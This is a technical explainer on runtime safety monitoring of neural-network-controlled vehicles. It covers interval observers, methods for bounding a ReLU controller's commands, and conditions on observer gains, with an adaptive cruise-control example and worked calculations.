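# Runtime safety monitoring of neural-network-controlled vehicles with state intervals and safe sets

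## The vehicle, its neural controller and the safety question

Runtime safety monitoring means checking a system against a safety requirement while it operates, instead of relying only on tests and proofs from before it went into service. For a vehicle steered or driven by a neural network, one kind of monitor computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on quantities such as position, speed and acceleration several times a second, and compares them with a set of safe states. The method comes from control engineering, where the algorithm that updates the bounds from a model and live measurements is called an interval observer.

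The usual example is adaptive cruise control, in which one car (the ego car) follows another (the lead car). A radar measures the distance between them, and a neural network turns that distance, the relative speed, the ego car's own speed and the driver's settings into an acceleration command. The monitor must determine whether the ego car is keeping a safe gap. If the computed bounds lie entirely inside the safe set, the car is safe, given the assumptions behind the bounds. If they do not, the car may be too close, or the bounds may be too wide to tell.

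The neural network makes safety difficult to ensure. Xiang (2021) points out in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* that a slight perturbation of the input can make a well-trained network's output completely wrong, and the measurements that feed a controller always carry some noise.

### The control loop

Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, describe the vehicle with two equations:

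$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + F\,g(x(t)) + w(t)$$

$$y(t) = C\,x(t) + v(t)$$

Here $t$ counts control periods, each 0.1 s long in the cruise-control example. The state $x(t)$ lists the quantities that, together with the inputs, determine how the vehicle will move. The command $u(t)$ comes from the controller and acts through the actuators, here the throttle and brakes. The matrix $A$ gives the effect of the present state on the next one, and $B$ gives the effect of the command. The term $g$ contains the nonlinear part of the physics, and $F$ determines which state components it affects. The disturbance $w(t)$ covers outside influences. The second equation describes the sensors, where $C$ selects or combines the state components they measure and $v(t)$ is the measurement noise. The matrices are known constants. The exact values of $w(t)$ and $v(t)$ are unknown, but the method assumes known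 lower and upper bounds on both.

The controller takes part of the measurement $y(t)$, together with reference signals such as the driver's chosen speed, and returns the command $u(t)$. This command changes the vehicle's state, and the sensors measure the new state, which closes the feedback loop. An error in a sensor reading therefore alters the command, which alters the vehicle's motion and so the next input to the network.

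In the cruise-control example the state has six components: position, speed and acceleration for each car. Position changes at the rate of the speed, and speed at the rate of the acceleration. The acceleration $a$ obeys

$$\dot a = -2a + 2u - 0.0001\,(\text{speed})^2,$$

so it moves towards the command $u$ with a lag of about half a second, less a small term for drag. Under the forward Euler rule (new value = old value + rate of change × step length) a step of 0.1 s gives $a(t+1) = 0.8\,a(t) + 0.2\,u(t) - 0.00001\,(\text{speed})^2$. The 0.8 is an entry of $A$, the 0.2 an entry of $B$, and the last coefficient an entry of $F$. The squared speeds of the two cars are the only nonlinear terms.

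The ego car has no access to the lead car's acceleration command. Lan and colleagues include this command in the disturbance $w(t)$, which therefore consists mostly of another driver's braking and accelerating. Xiang bounds the command between −3 and 2 m/s² because a car can physically brake and accelerate only within limits.

### What the network computes

A feedforward ReLU network works through its layers in order, with no memory of earlier inputs. Write $z_0$ for the list of inputs. Each hidden layer $i$ multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights $W_i$, adds a list of constants $b_i$, and replaces every negative result by zero:

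$$z_i = \max(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i,\ 0).$$

That replacement is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The last layer multiplies and adds without it, and the result is the command.

Lan and colleagues trained a four-layer network with ten ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. Its five inputs are the set speed, the time gap, the distance to the lead car, the relative speed and the ego speed. For any fixed pattern of which neurons output zero and which pass their value on, the network is a linear formula plus a constant. The difficulty is that three hidden layers of ten neurons allow up to $2^{30}$ patterns, about a billion, and a small change in the measured distance can move the network from one pattern to another.

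### The spacing rule

The example needs a definition of "safe". Lan and colleagues use a required gap that grows with the ego car's speed:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = 1.4 \times \text{ego speed} + 10.$$

The 10 m is the standstill distance, the gap that remains when the ego car stops. The 1.4 s is the time gap, the time the ego car would need to cover the rest of the required distance at its present speed. The rule requires 38 m at 20 m/s and 52 m at 30 m/s, the driver-set speed in the simulation. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) expresses the same rule as a safe set, the set of all states in which lead position minus ego position is at least 10 plus 1.4 times ego speed.

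A car that falls below this gap breaks a spacing rule but has not yet collided. For example, a car at 20 m/s with 37 m of clear road in front of it violates the rule. The literature is not careful about this distinction. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a friendly competition among verification tools, introduces its cruise-control benchmark as a check for a collision within 5 s but then formalises it as the gap condition, which is much stricter.

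The controller is designed to have two modes. When the gap is at least $d_{\text{safe}}$, the ego car holds the set speed, and when the gap is smaller, the controller works to bring it back to exactly $d_{\text{safe}}$. Ordinary following behind a slower car therefore takes place right at the edge of the safe set. Bounds of any width will tend to straddle that edge, even when the controller works as designed.

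### Intervals, boxes and what makes a bound sound

An interval is a lower and an upper bound on a single number. A state interval gives one such pair for every component of the state at one moment, and together the pairs form a box, here with six dimensions. The simulation of Lan and colleagues starts from this one:

| State component | True value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead position (m) | 50 | 49 | 51 |
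| Lead speed (m/s) | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Lead acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Ego position (m) | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Ego speed (m/s) | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Ego acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A bound is sound if it contains the true value whenever the stated assumptions hold. One assumption in the simulation is that the noise on every measurement is at most 0.001 in size. If a sensor's noise exceeds that limit, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the algorithm is working correctly.

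To carry bounds through the model, the monitor has to multiply intervals by matrices, and a negative matrix entry swaps the roles of the lower and upper bounds. For example, the gap is the lead car's position minus the ego car's. If the lead car is between 49 and 51 m and the ego car is between 9 and 11 m, the gap is at least 49 − 11 = 38 m and at most 51 − 9 = 42 m. Subtracting lower from lower and upper from upper would give 40 m for both bounds, wrongly fixing the gap at a single value.

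The general rule splits the matrix by sign. For a matrix $X$, let $X^+$ keep the positive entries and put zero everywhere else, and let $X^- = X^+ - X$, which holds the sizes of the negative entries. If $\underline{x} \le x \le \overline{x}$, component by component, then

$$X^+\underline{x} - X^-\overline{x} \;\le\; Xx \;\le\; X^+\overline{x} - X^-\underline{x}.$$

For the gap, $X = [1,\ -1]$, so $X^+ = [1,\ 0]$ and $X^- = [0,\ 1]$. The lower bound is 49 − 11 = 38 m and the upper bound is 51 − 9 = 42 m.

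The same rule bounds the margin, which is the gap minus the required gap. The lower bound uses the smallest gap and the highest ego speed, giving 38 − (1.4 × 21 + 10) = −1.4 m. The upper bound uses the largest gap and the lowest ego speed, giving 42 − (1.4 × 19 + 10) = 5.4 m. The true margin is 40 − 38 = 2 m, so the car starts with more than the required gap, but this can't be proved from the starting box because the lower bound is negative.

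The rule gives exact bounds for one row of a matrix, because some corner of the box attains each bound. Combining several results into a new box loses precision. For example, if the gap, [38, 42], and the ego position, [9, 11], are kept as separate intervals, the new box includes the combination of a 42 m gap and an ego position of 11 m. That puts the lead car at 53 m, when it cannot be beyond 51 m. The new box is an over-approximation, which means it contains every possible state and some impossible ones. This does not affect soundness, but the excess can build up from step to step.

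### Why a proof before driving does not replace the monitor

Engineers can also try to prove the controller safe once, before the car is on the road. Such offline verification usually starts from a fixed set of initial states, computes an over-approximation of the reachable set (all the states the vehicle could be in within a given horizon) and compares it with the safety rule. In the benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, the lead car starts between 90 and 110 m at about 32 m/s, the ego car starts between 10 and 11 m at about 30 m/s, and the lead car then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². The tool CORA takes a little over 3 s to verify the spacing rule for the next 5 s.

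The traditional objection to verification is the computation time. Xiang cites properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network that took more than 100 hours to verify, and Lan and colleagues call reachability analysis computationally demanding. This objection is now much weaker for cruise control. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, ran a discrete-time version of the benchmark on six tools. Their own took 0.5 s, the slowest took 111 s, and one gave no conclusive answer. Half a second is far less than 100 hours, but it is still five control periods, whereas the optimisation problems in Lan and colleagues' monitor take an average of 0.006 s per step.

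Other problems remain hard, including a spacecraft-docking benchmark that neither Akinwande and colleagues nor CORA could settle, although it has only four state components. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the best tool solved all 50 instances of a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark, while the last-placed tool solved 19.

The more serious limitation is the proof's scope, which depends on the choice of starting box. The competition benchmark begins with at least 26 m more than the required gap. The simulation by Lan and colleagues begins with 2 m more than the required gap, at a different speed, and lies entirely outside the benchmark's initial set. A proof for the benchmark therefore does not apply to the simulation, even if the network is identical. It also does not cover a lead car that brakes at −3 m/s² instead of −2 m/s².

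Offline analysis can account for disturbances by enlarging the sets. The definition that Akinwande and colleagues use already includes a set of admissible perturbations, so Lan and colleagues' claim that offline analysis is unable to account for disturbances and measurement noise is too strong. But an offline calculation has to cover every admissible disturbance at once, over the whole horizon. If the lead car may choose any command between −3 and 2 m/s², the equations above imply that this freedom alone spreads its possible position over about 50 m after 5 s, compared with under 2 mm after a single control period.

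Offline proofs can also cover much longer horizons than 5 s. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a criterion under which a network for highway driving is safe on an infinite time horizon. For every input inside an invariant set (one that the vehicle never leaves once inside), the network's output must satisfy a condition derived from the proof. Where such a proof succeeds, it resolves the objections about short horizons and small starting boxes, but it still depends on the model. A car with worn brakes or a faulty radar may no longer obey the equations that the theorem assumes.

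A monitor also relies on a model, so it does not fully avoid this problem, but it gets a new measurement every period. Xiang describes offline methods as open-loop, even when they are fast enough to run in the car, whereas an observer uses feedback to correct its bounds with the latest sensor measurements. In the starting box above, the margin could be anything from −1.4 to 5.4 m. A single reading of the gap and the ego speed, with noise of at most 0.001 on each, determines it to within 2.4 mm. A real radar would need a wider noise bound, but the gain would still be large. And if a reading falls outside the interval the model predicted, at least one assumption has failed, which a proof completed months earlier could not have revealed.

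These sensors are accurate enough that the present gap hardly needs an observer. The bounds are useful for the accelerations of both cars, which the sensors don't measure in this example, and for the state one period ahead, which depends on the network's next command.

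## Bounding what the neural network can command

The controller network is a fixed formula, so a monitor that has the exact inputs can compute the exact command. Often the monitor has only an interval for each input and must turn these into an interval for the command. For example, to predict the car's state two control periods ahead, it needs the command that the network will compute from the next sensor reading. That reading has not been taken yet, so the monitor can only put bounds on it.

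For the starting box of the cruise-control simulation, the network's inputs are a gap of 38 to 42 m, a relative speed of −2 to 2 m/s and an ego speed of 19 to 21 m/s, with each range widened slightly for sensor noise. The monitor has exact values for the set speed and the time gap.

The crudest bound does not use the network. If the car clips every command to between −3 and 2 m/s², that range is a sound bound for any controller. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*, object that such global bounds disregard all interaction between the controller and the vehicle. The range here is the same at a gap of 40 m as at 400 m. With the model's factor of 0.2, a command interval 5 m/s² wide adds 1 m/s² to the width of the ego acceleration interval in one period. To get a narrower interval, the monitor has to use the network's weights.

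### Interval propagation

The simplest method applies the sign-splitting rule to one layer after another. Suppose the monitor has bounds $\underline{z}_{i-1} \le z_{i-1} \le \overline{z}_{i-1}$ on the outputs of one layer. The bounds for the next hidden layer are

$$\underline{z}_i = \max(W_i^+\underline{z}_{i-1} - W_i^-\overline{z}_{i-1} + b_i,\ 0),$$

$$\overline{z}_i = \max(W_i^+\overline{z}_{i-1} - W_i^-\underline{z}_{i-1} + b_i,\ 0),$$

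and the last layer uses the same formulas without the maximum. Xiang calls the two recursions auxiliary neural networks, because each has the layers and biases of the original network.

The proof that these bounds are sound also goes layer by layer. If the bounds on one layer's outputs hold, the sign-splitting rule gives valid bounds on the next layer's values before activation. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the lower bound, the true value and the upper bound keeps them in order. The argument works for any activation function with this property, including the tanh in Xiang's cruise-control network. Every weight appears in only one of $W_i^+$ and $W_i^-$, so computing both bounds takes about as much arithmetic as running the network twice.

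The drawback is the width of the result. Subtracting the lower recursion from the upper one shows that each layer multiplies the widths by at most $|W_i|$, the matrix of weight sizes without their signs. For a ReLU network with $L$ layers, the command interval can therefore be as wide as

$$|W_L|\,|W_{L-1}|\cdots|W_1|\,(\overline{z}_0 - \underline{z}_0).$$

In the real network positive and negative weights partly cancel. In this product they add up, and the excess can grow with every layer.

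A network with two neurons is enough to see the problem. Let the input $z$ lie in [−1, 1] and let the output be

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z+2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z+1).$$

Neither neuron ever receives a negative value, so the output is always $(z+2)-(z+1) = 1$. Interval propagation puts the first neuron in [1, 3] and the second in [0, 2], and subtracting gives [1 − 2, 3 − 0] = [−1, 3]. Reaching the lower bound would require the first neuron to be 1, which happens only at $z=-1$, and the second to be 2, which happens only at $z=1$. Interval propagation includes this impossible combination because the separate intervals don't record that both neurons receive the same $z$.

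The effect is a general property of interval arithmetic. Harapanahalli and colleagues give the example of $(x+1)^2$ for $x$ in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives the correct range, [0, 4], for this form, but it gives [−1, 4] for the expanded form $x^2+2x+1$ because it treats $x^2$ and $2x$ as if they varied independently.

### One binary variable per neuron

Lan and colleagues remove this excess by giving the whole network to an optimisation solver. For one neuron, let $\hat z$ be the value before the ReLU and $z$ the value after it, and let interval propagation supply bounds $l \le \hat z \le u$ with $l<0<u$. A binary variable $\sigma$ is 1 if the neuron passes its value on and 0 if it outputs zero. Four inequalities then describe the neuron exactly:

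$$z \ge \hat z,\qquad z \ge 0,\qquad z \le \sigma u,\qquad z \le \hat z - (1-\sigma)\,l.$$

With $\sigma=1$, the first and last inequalities force $z=\hat z$, and the second then requires $\hat z \ge 0$. With $\sigma=0$, the second and third force $z=0$, and the first requires $\hat z\le 0$. The rest of the network is linear, so the full problem is a mixed-integer linear program. The solver minimises the command to find the lower bound and maximises it to find the upper bound.

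No narrower interval would be sound over the same input box. Every solution to the constraints corresponds to a run of the network on some input in the box, so the network outputs both the minimum and the maximum command for some inputs. In the two-neuron example, both neurons share the variable $z$, and the solver returns exactly 1 for both bounds. The loose $l$ and $u$ from interval propagation don't affect the answer, but they do affect the solver's speed, because a neuron with $l\ge 0$ or $u \le 0$ can only be in one state and needs no binary variable.

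The result is the tightest possible for the input box, but the box may contain impossible inputs. The box above allows an ego speed of 21 m/s together with a relative speed of +2 m/s. The lead car would then be travelling at 23 m/s, but its speed interval ends at 21 m/s. The solver's bounds must still include the network's command for that case unless a constraint is added to keep the lead car's speed within its interval.

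In the cruise-control simulation, the optimisation gave much tighter intervals than the auxiliary networks for the command, the ego speed and the ego acceleration, and similar intervals for the other states. This pattern is expected, since the ego car's command doesn't act on the lead car.

In the worst case, the solver's computing time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. It averaged 0.006 s per step in Lan and colleagues' simulation, or 6% of the control period, but a monitor has to meet its deadline at every step. If the solver runs out of time, the monitor can use interval propagation instead, or the bound that the solver has proved so far. It must not use the best solution found so far, because a lower command may still exist.

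Larger networks are harder to bound. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe mixed-integer methods as limited to relatively shallow networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, and as scaling poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. These methods cannot encode a tanh network exactly, because tanh is not piecewise linear.

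### Linear relaxations

Between these two methods lies a family of algorithms that replace each ReLU by a pair of straight lines. The best known is CROWN, which dates from 2018. For a neuron with $l<0<u$ the lines are

$$\alpha \hat z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(\hat z - l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can be chosen freely. Neurons whose input cannot change sign over the interval need no approximation.

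CROWN works backwards from the command. For a lower bound, it starts with the last layer's formula and replaces each ReLU with its lower line where the weight is positive and its upper line where the weight is negative. Inserting the previous layer's weights gives a linear formula in that layer's inputs, and CROWN repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain. The resulting linear function lies below the command everywhere in the input box, so its minimum, which occurs at a corner of the box, is the lower bound. Terms that share an input can cancel before CROWN substitutes the input intervals. On [−1, 1], the two-neuron example reduces to $(z+2)-(z+1)$, so CROWN gives the exact value, 1.

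The methods give different answers if $z$ ranges over [−3, 1]. The output is then 0 up to $z=-2$, rises to 1 at $z=-1$ and stays there. The values before activation lie in [−1, 3] for the first neuron and in [−2, 2] for the second, so the lower bound is the minimum of

$$\alpha(z+2) - \tfrac12(z+3).$$

This expression falls to −1 at $z=-3$ when $\alpha=1$, but equals −0.5 everywhere when $\alpha=\tfrac12$, which is the best any slope can give. A variant called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes.

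| Method, for $z$ in [−3, 1] | Bounds on the output | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | [−2, 3] | 5 |
| CROWN with all slopes at 1 | [−1, 2] | 3 |
| α-CROWN | [−0.5, 1.5] | 2 |
| Mixed-integer program | [0, 1] | 1 |

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, trace the remaining excess to the box around each layer's pre-activation values. α-CROWN chooses lines that are valid for every combination of values in that box, including combinations the network cannot produce. In the example, the second neuron's value is always the first's minus 1, so the possible pairs form a line segment, but α-CROWN's lines have to hold over a whole rectangle. Chiu and colleagues' method keeps more of the true shape. Their main results concern inputs inside a Euclidean ball, where the loss of tightness is severe because a box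 around an $n$-dimensional ball reaches $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball does. A monitor's input set is already a box, so their reported gains may not carry over. The monitor's bounds still lose some tightness after the first layer, though less severely, because the weights tilt the box.

Splitting the input box also tightens the bounds. If the monitor cuts [−3, 1] at its midpoint and runs α-CROWN on each half, it gets [0, 1] for the left half and exactly 1 for the right, which together give the true range. Branch-and-bound verifiers keep splitting wherever the result is still inconclusive, and according to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. Chiu and colleagues note that the approach becomes less effective as the input region grows, because more neurons can change sign. It therefore works better for a monitor with accurate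 sensors and a short horizon, because its boxes are small.

A linear relaxation also keeps some information about how the command depends on the state, which an interval discards. If the network brakes harder when the gap is small, a command interval allows the hardest braking at any gap in the box, whereas a linear bound ties the command to the gap. To keep this information, Shen and Chou (2026) carry the linear form through their predictions of the vehicle's motion in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. Harapanahalli and colleagues applied CROWN to a vehicle controller with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that sets a driving force and a wheel angle every 0.25 s. In their method, linear bounds computed for one box are valid for every smaller box inside it, so a monitor can reuse them with almost no extra computation.

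### What the extra tightness costs

Li and colleagues report that one backward pass of CROWN takes about as long as one gradient calculation. But the lines for each neuron depend on its $l$ and $u$, and the tightest way to get those is to run a backward pass for every neuron. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) point out in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* that this takes longer than two forward runs of the network by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of neurons. They measured three of the methods in the same software package. Tightness here is the width of the computed interval divided by the width of the range found by sampling, so 1 is ideal.

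| Method | Tightness, 4 layers | Time, 4 layers | Tightness, 8 layers | Time, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 1.17 | 1.2 ms | 1.05 | 2.4 ms |
| CROWN | 1.13 | 14 ms | 1.26 | 54 ms |
| α-CROWN | 1.00 | 1,070 ms | 1.00 | 4,330 ms |

The tightness figures make interval propagation look better than it generally is, because Fingerhut and colleagues built networks that suit interval bounds. Each is the difference of two networks whose outputs never decrease when an input rises. For ordinary networks, Li and colleagues expect backward propagation to give much tighter bounds than intervals. Still, the eight-layer result shows that CROWN isn't always better than interval propagation. Both methods are sound, so a monitor can run both and keep the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound.

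Computation times matter more for a monitor that runs every 100 ms. CROWN finishes within that period at both depths, but α-CROWN takes ten times that long even with four layers. The mixed-integer program's 6 ms came from a different network and different software, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the exact method is fast enough for a controller with 30 hidden neurons and that a relaxation would add little benefit. Relaxations become important for large networks. According to Chiu and colleagues, bound propagation can handle millions of neurons.

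Splitting can add little computing time by comparison. In a test by Shen and Chou, dividing the input set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the predicted state sets by 70% and increased the time from 2.1 to 4.8 ms. They ran the test on a powerful desktop graphics card, which a production car may not have.

### When the command is already known

A monitor that receives the same readings as the network doesn't need any of these methods to bound the current command. It can run a copy of the network on the reading or read the command the network sent, and either way the command interval has zero width.

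This applies to the cruise-control simulation, because Lan and colleagues' observer receives every reading that feeds the network. They still compute the command interval from the bounds on the state. Running the network once on the actual reading would take less time and, provided the actuators carry out the command, give state bounds at least as narrow as those from either method they compare.

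The monitor still needs bounds on the command to predict past the present command, because later commands depend on future sensor readings. It also needs them if the network has an input that the monitor cannot access. For example, the lead car might send its position to the network over a wireless link that the monitor cannot read, so the monitor has only its own bounds on that position.

Command intervals can also help detect faults. In one of Lan and colleagues' tests, an actuator fault with an amplitude of 0.3 m/s² pushed the command outside the mixed-integer interval but not outside the looser interval from the auxiliary networks. A copy of the network would also have exposed this fault, since the actual command would differ from the copy's. A faulty sensor is harder to catch with a copy, which would receive the same wrong reading and produce the same wrong command.

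Whether the command is known also affects the design of the observer. Its gains are matrices that determine how strongly each new reading corrects the state bounds, and an engineer computes them before the car drives. In Xiang's analysis, if the network takes the state itself as input, the monitor has only bounds on that input, and the conditions on the gains include the product of weight sizes given earlier. With large weights, these conditions may have no solution. The bounds can then still be sound, but they are not guaranteed to stay narrow enough to be useful.

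If the network takes the measurement as input, both auxiliary networks receive the same reading and return the same command. The product of weights then drops out of the conditions on the gains, which depend only on the vehicle model. A controller with a million neurons therefore allows the same gains as one with thirty, although it takes longer to run. If another input, such as a driver setting, is known only to within an interval, it adds a fixed amount to the uncertainty but does not change these conditions.

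Xiang's derivation assumes measurements without noise. Noise affects the bounds on the state when the observer uses a noisy reading to correct them. It doesn't make the command uncertain, because the network and the monitor receive the same reading.

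## Updating the state bounds with each measurement

In every control period, an interval observer combines the old state interval with the latest sensor reading and computes a state interval for the next period. How much the reading narrows the bounds depends on the gain, written $L$ from here on. (In the previous section $L$ stood for the number of layers in a network.)

### From the vehicle model to two update rules

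The sensor equation $y = Cx + v$ can also be written $y - Cx - v = 0$. Multiplying this zero by $L$ and adding it to the vehicle model gives

$$x(t+1) = (A-LC)\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + F\,g(x(t)) + L\,y(t) - L\,v(t) + w(t).$$

The equation holds for every choice of $L$ because the added term is zero. Adding it helps because the unknown state is now multiplied by $A-LC$ instead of $A$, and the difference is computed from the known reading $y(t)$.

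Apart from the matrices and the reading, the monitor has only bounds for the quantities on the right-hand side. To get the new upper bound, it gives each of these the value that makes the right-hand side as large as possible, using the sign-splitting rule where a matrix may contain negative entries:

$$\begin{aligned}\overline{x}(t+1) = {}& (A-LC)\,\overline{x}(t) + B^+\overline{u}(t) - B^-\underline{u}(t) + F^+\overline{g}(t) - F^-\underline{g}(t)\\ & + L\,y(t) - L^+\underline{v}(t) + L^-\overline{v}(t) + \overline{w}(t).\end{aligned}$$

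The lower bound uses the opposite extremes:

$$\begin{aligned}\underline{x}(t+1) = {}& (A-LC)\,\underline{x}(t) + B^+\underline{u}(t) - B^-\overline{u}(t) + F^+\underline{g}(t) - F^-\overline{g}(t)\\ & + L\,y(t) - L^+\overline{v}(t) + L^-\underline{v}(t) + \underline{w}(t).\end{aligned}$$

This observer is from Lan and colleagues. The command bounds $\underline{u}$ and $\overline{u}$ come from the network, and they are equal if the monitor already has the command.

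### Why the bounds contain the true state

The rules apply $A-LC$ to the old upper and lower bounds without separating its positive and negative entries. This is correct only if $A-LC$ has no negative entries, which is the main condition on the gain $L$.

For the proof, let $\overline{e} = \overline{x} - x$ be the distance from the true state up to the upper bound, and $\underline{e} = x - \underline{x}$ the distance down to the lower bound. The bounds are sound as long as neither has a negative component. Subtracting the true equation from the upper rule gives

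$$\overline{e}(t+1) = (A-LC)\,\overline{e}(t) + \overline{r}(t),$$

where $\overline{r}(t)$ adds up the differences between the worst-case and the actual values of the command, nonlinear, noise and disturbance terms. The argument then runs as follows.

1. At the start, $\overline{e}(0) \ge 0$ and $\underline{e}(0)\ge 0$, because the initial box contains the true state.
2. Suppose both errors are non-negative at time $t$. The true state is then inside the box, so the bounds that the monitor computed from the box for the command and the nonlinear term are valid. The bounds on noise and disturbance hold by assumption. Hence $\overline{r}(t)\ge 0$.
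3. A matrix without negative entries, multiplied by a list without negative entries, gives a list without negative entries. Hence $(A-LC)\,\overline{e}(t)\ge 0$.
4. The sum $\overline{e}(t+1)$ is therefore non-negative. The same steps work for $\underline{e}$, and the argument repeats at every later time.

In continuous time the condition is weaker, because only the off-diagonal entries of $A-LC$ have to be non-negative (such a matrix is called Metzler). The error obeys $\dot{e} = (A-LC)\,e + r$ with $r \ge 0$. To become negative, a component $e_i$ would first have to reach zero. When $e_i = 0$, the diagonal term is zero, and the other components and $r$ cannot decrease $e_i$.

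Xiang gives a two-state example with

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}-2&1\\3&-5\end{bmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\end{bmatrix},$$

and uses separate gains for the two bounds, $(0,\ 12.04)$ for the lower and $(1,\ 8.00)$ for the upper. With the upper gain, the top-right entry of $A-LC$ is $1-1=0$, so the first number in that gain is already as large as the condition allows. With the lower gain, the bottom-right entry is −17.04, which is acceptable in continuous time because it lies on the diagonal.

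This observer may not be acceptable when a computer runs it in discrete time steps. Under the forward Euler rule with step length $h$, the matrix becomes $I + h(A-LC)$, and its bottom-right entry is $1 - 17.04h$, which is negative for any step longer than about 0.059 s. If the observer were designed in continuous time and then run with Euler steps of 0.1 s, the soundness proof would no longer apply.

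### How wide the bounds become

Write $\delta x = \overline{x}-\underline{x}$ for the width of the state interval, and similarly for the other quantities. Subtracting the lower rule from the upper one gives

$$\delta x(t+1) = (A-LC)\,\delta x(t) + |B|\,\delta u(t) + |F|\,\delta g(t) + |L|\,\delta v(t) + \delta w(t).$$

The reading $y(t)$ moves the interval up or down but does not affect its width. The gain alone determines how much of the old width remains.

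A case with a single state shows the trade-offs. Let

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t),\qquad y(t) = x(t)+v(t),$$

with $w$ between −0.1 and 0.1 and $v$ between −0.05 and 0.05. The disturbance interval is 0.2 wide and the noise interval 0.1 wide, so for $0\le L\le 1$

$$\delta x(t+1) = (1-L)\,\delta x(t) + 0.1L + 0.2.$$

| Gain $L$ | New width | Long-run width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | old width + 0.2 | grows without limit |
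| 0.5 | 0.5 × old width + 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 × old width + 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose the interval is [4, 6], the reading is 5.1 and $L=0.8$. The new upper bound is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 5.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 5.42, and the new lower bound is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5.1 − 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.1 = 4.74. The width falls from 2 to 0.68, then to 0.42 and 0.36 after the next two readings.

With $L=1$, the observer discards the old bounds and rebuilds the interval from the reading, which gives the narrowest long-run interval here. A smaller gain is better only while the old interval is narrower than the noise interval, such as just after the vehicle starts from an exactly known position.

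When $L>1$, the soundness proof fails because $1-L$ is negative, and the bounds can exclude the true position. Take $L=1.2$, a true position of 0 and an upper bound of 2. The assumptions allow a reading of −0.05 and a disturbance of 0.1, which give a new upper bound of −0.2 × 2 − 1.2 × 0.05 + 1.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 = −0.3. The true position is now 0.1, which is above this bound. Splitting $A-LC$ by sign as well would make the bounds sound again, but the interval would then settle at a width of 0.40, which is no improvement over $L=1$.

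The interval of width 0.30 bounds the next state before the next reading arrives. Once the reading $y$ arrives, the true state must also lie between $y-0.05$ and $y+0.05$, a range only 0.1 wide. A monitor can therefore keep the overlap of the two intervals, which contains the true state because both intervals do. The update rules above don't include this step, but it takes almost no computation.

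### Soundness without stability

With $L=0$ the bounds always remain sound, but after 100 steps the interval is 20 units wider than at the start. A containment check can then pass only if the safe set is very large. Xiang warns that an observer that satisfies only the soundness condition may have bounds that diverge to infinity.

This is why the gain must also make the width equation stable. *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* (Lan, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the 2024 design, expresses the width as a function of time. The initial width contributes $(A-LC)^t\,\delta x(0)$, which decays to zero if every eigenvalue of $A-LC$ has magnitude below 1. In the scalar case this means $L>0$, and soundness also requires $L\le 1$.

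Stability of $A-LC$ isn't enough to keep the state interval bounded, because $\delta u$ and $\delta g$ can depend on $\delta x$. A wider state interval widens the range of network inputs, which widens the command interval and then the next state interval. If this loop added 0.9 times the old width in the scalar case with $L=0.8$, the new width would be 1.1 times the old one plus 0.28, and it would grow without limit even though $1-L$ is only 0.2.

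The loop breaks if the monitor has the network's exact command, because $\delta u$ is then zero. It also breaks if the car clips commands to between −3 and 2 m/s², because $\delta u$ then can't exceed 5 m/s², however wide the state interval becomes. With clipping, the bounds may still be too wide to be useful, but the network can't make them diverge.

### What the gain cannot recover in cruise control

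In the simulation by Lan and colleagues, the sensors measure the ego car's position and speed, the gap and the relative speed, but neither car's acceleration. The non-negativity condition prevents the observer from inferring the lead car's acceleration from changes in its speed.

The reason is in the row of $A$ for the lead car's acceleration. It contains 0.8 for the acceleration itself and zeros for everything else. A gain that raises the acceleration estimate when the measured speed is higher than expected would put a negative number in place of one of those zeros. A gain of the opposite sign is allowed, but it only adds width. The best choice is no correction at all, which leaves

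$$\delta a(t+1) = 0.8\,\delta a(t) + 0.2\times 5,$$

apart from a negligible drag term. The interval starts 2 m/s² wide, reaches 4.7 m/s² after one second and approaches 5 m/s², the full range between the lead car's hardest braking and hardest acceleration. So the observer ends up with less information about this acceleration than it started with.

The same thing happens in Lan's 2023 simulation, where the interval for the lead car's acceleration stays at −3 to 2 m/s² throughout the run. This is harder to explain, because the sensors in that paper do measure the acceleration. With the paper's printed gain and a control period of 0.05 s, the equations imply an interval only about 0.5 m/s² wide.

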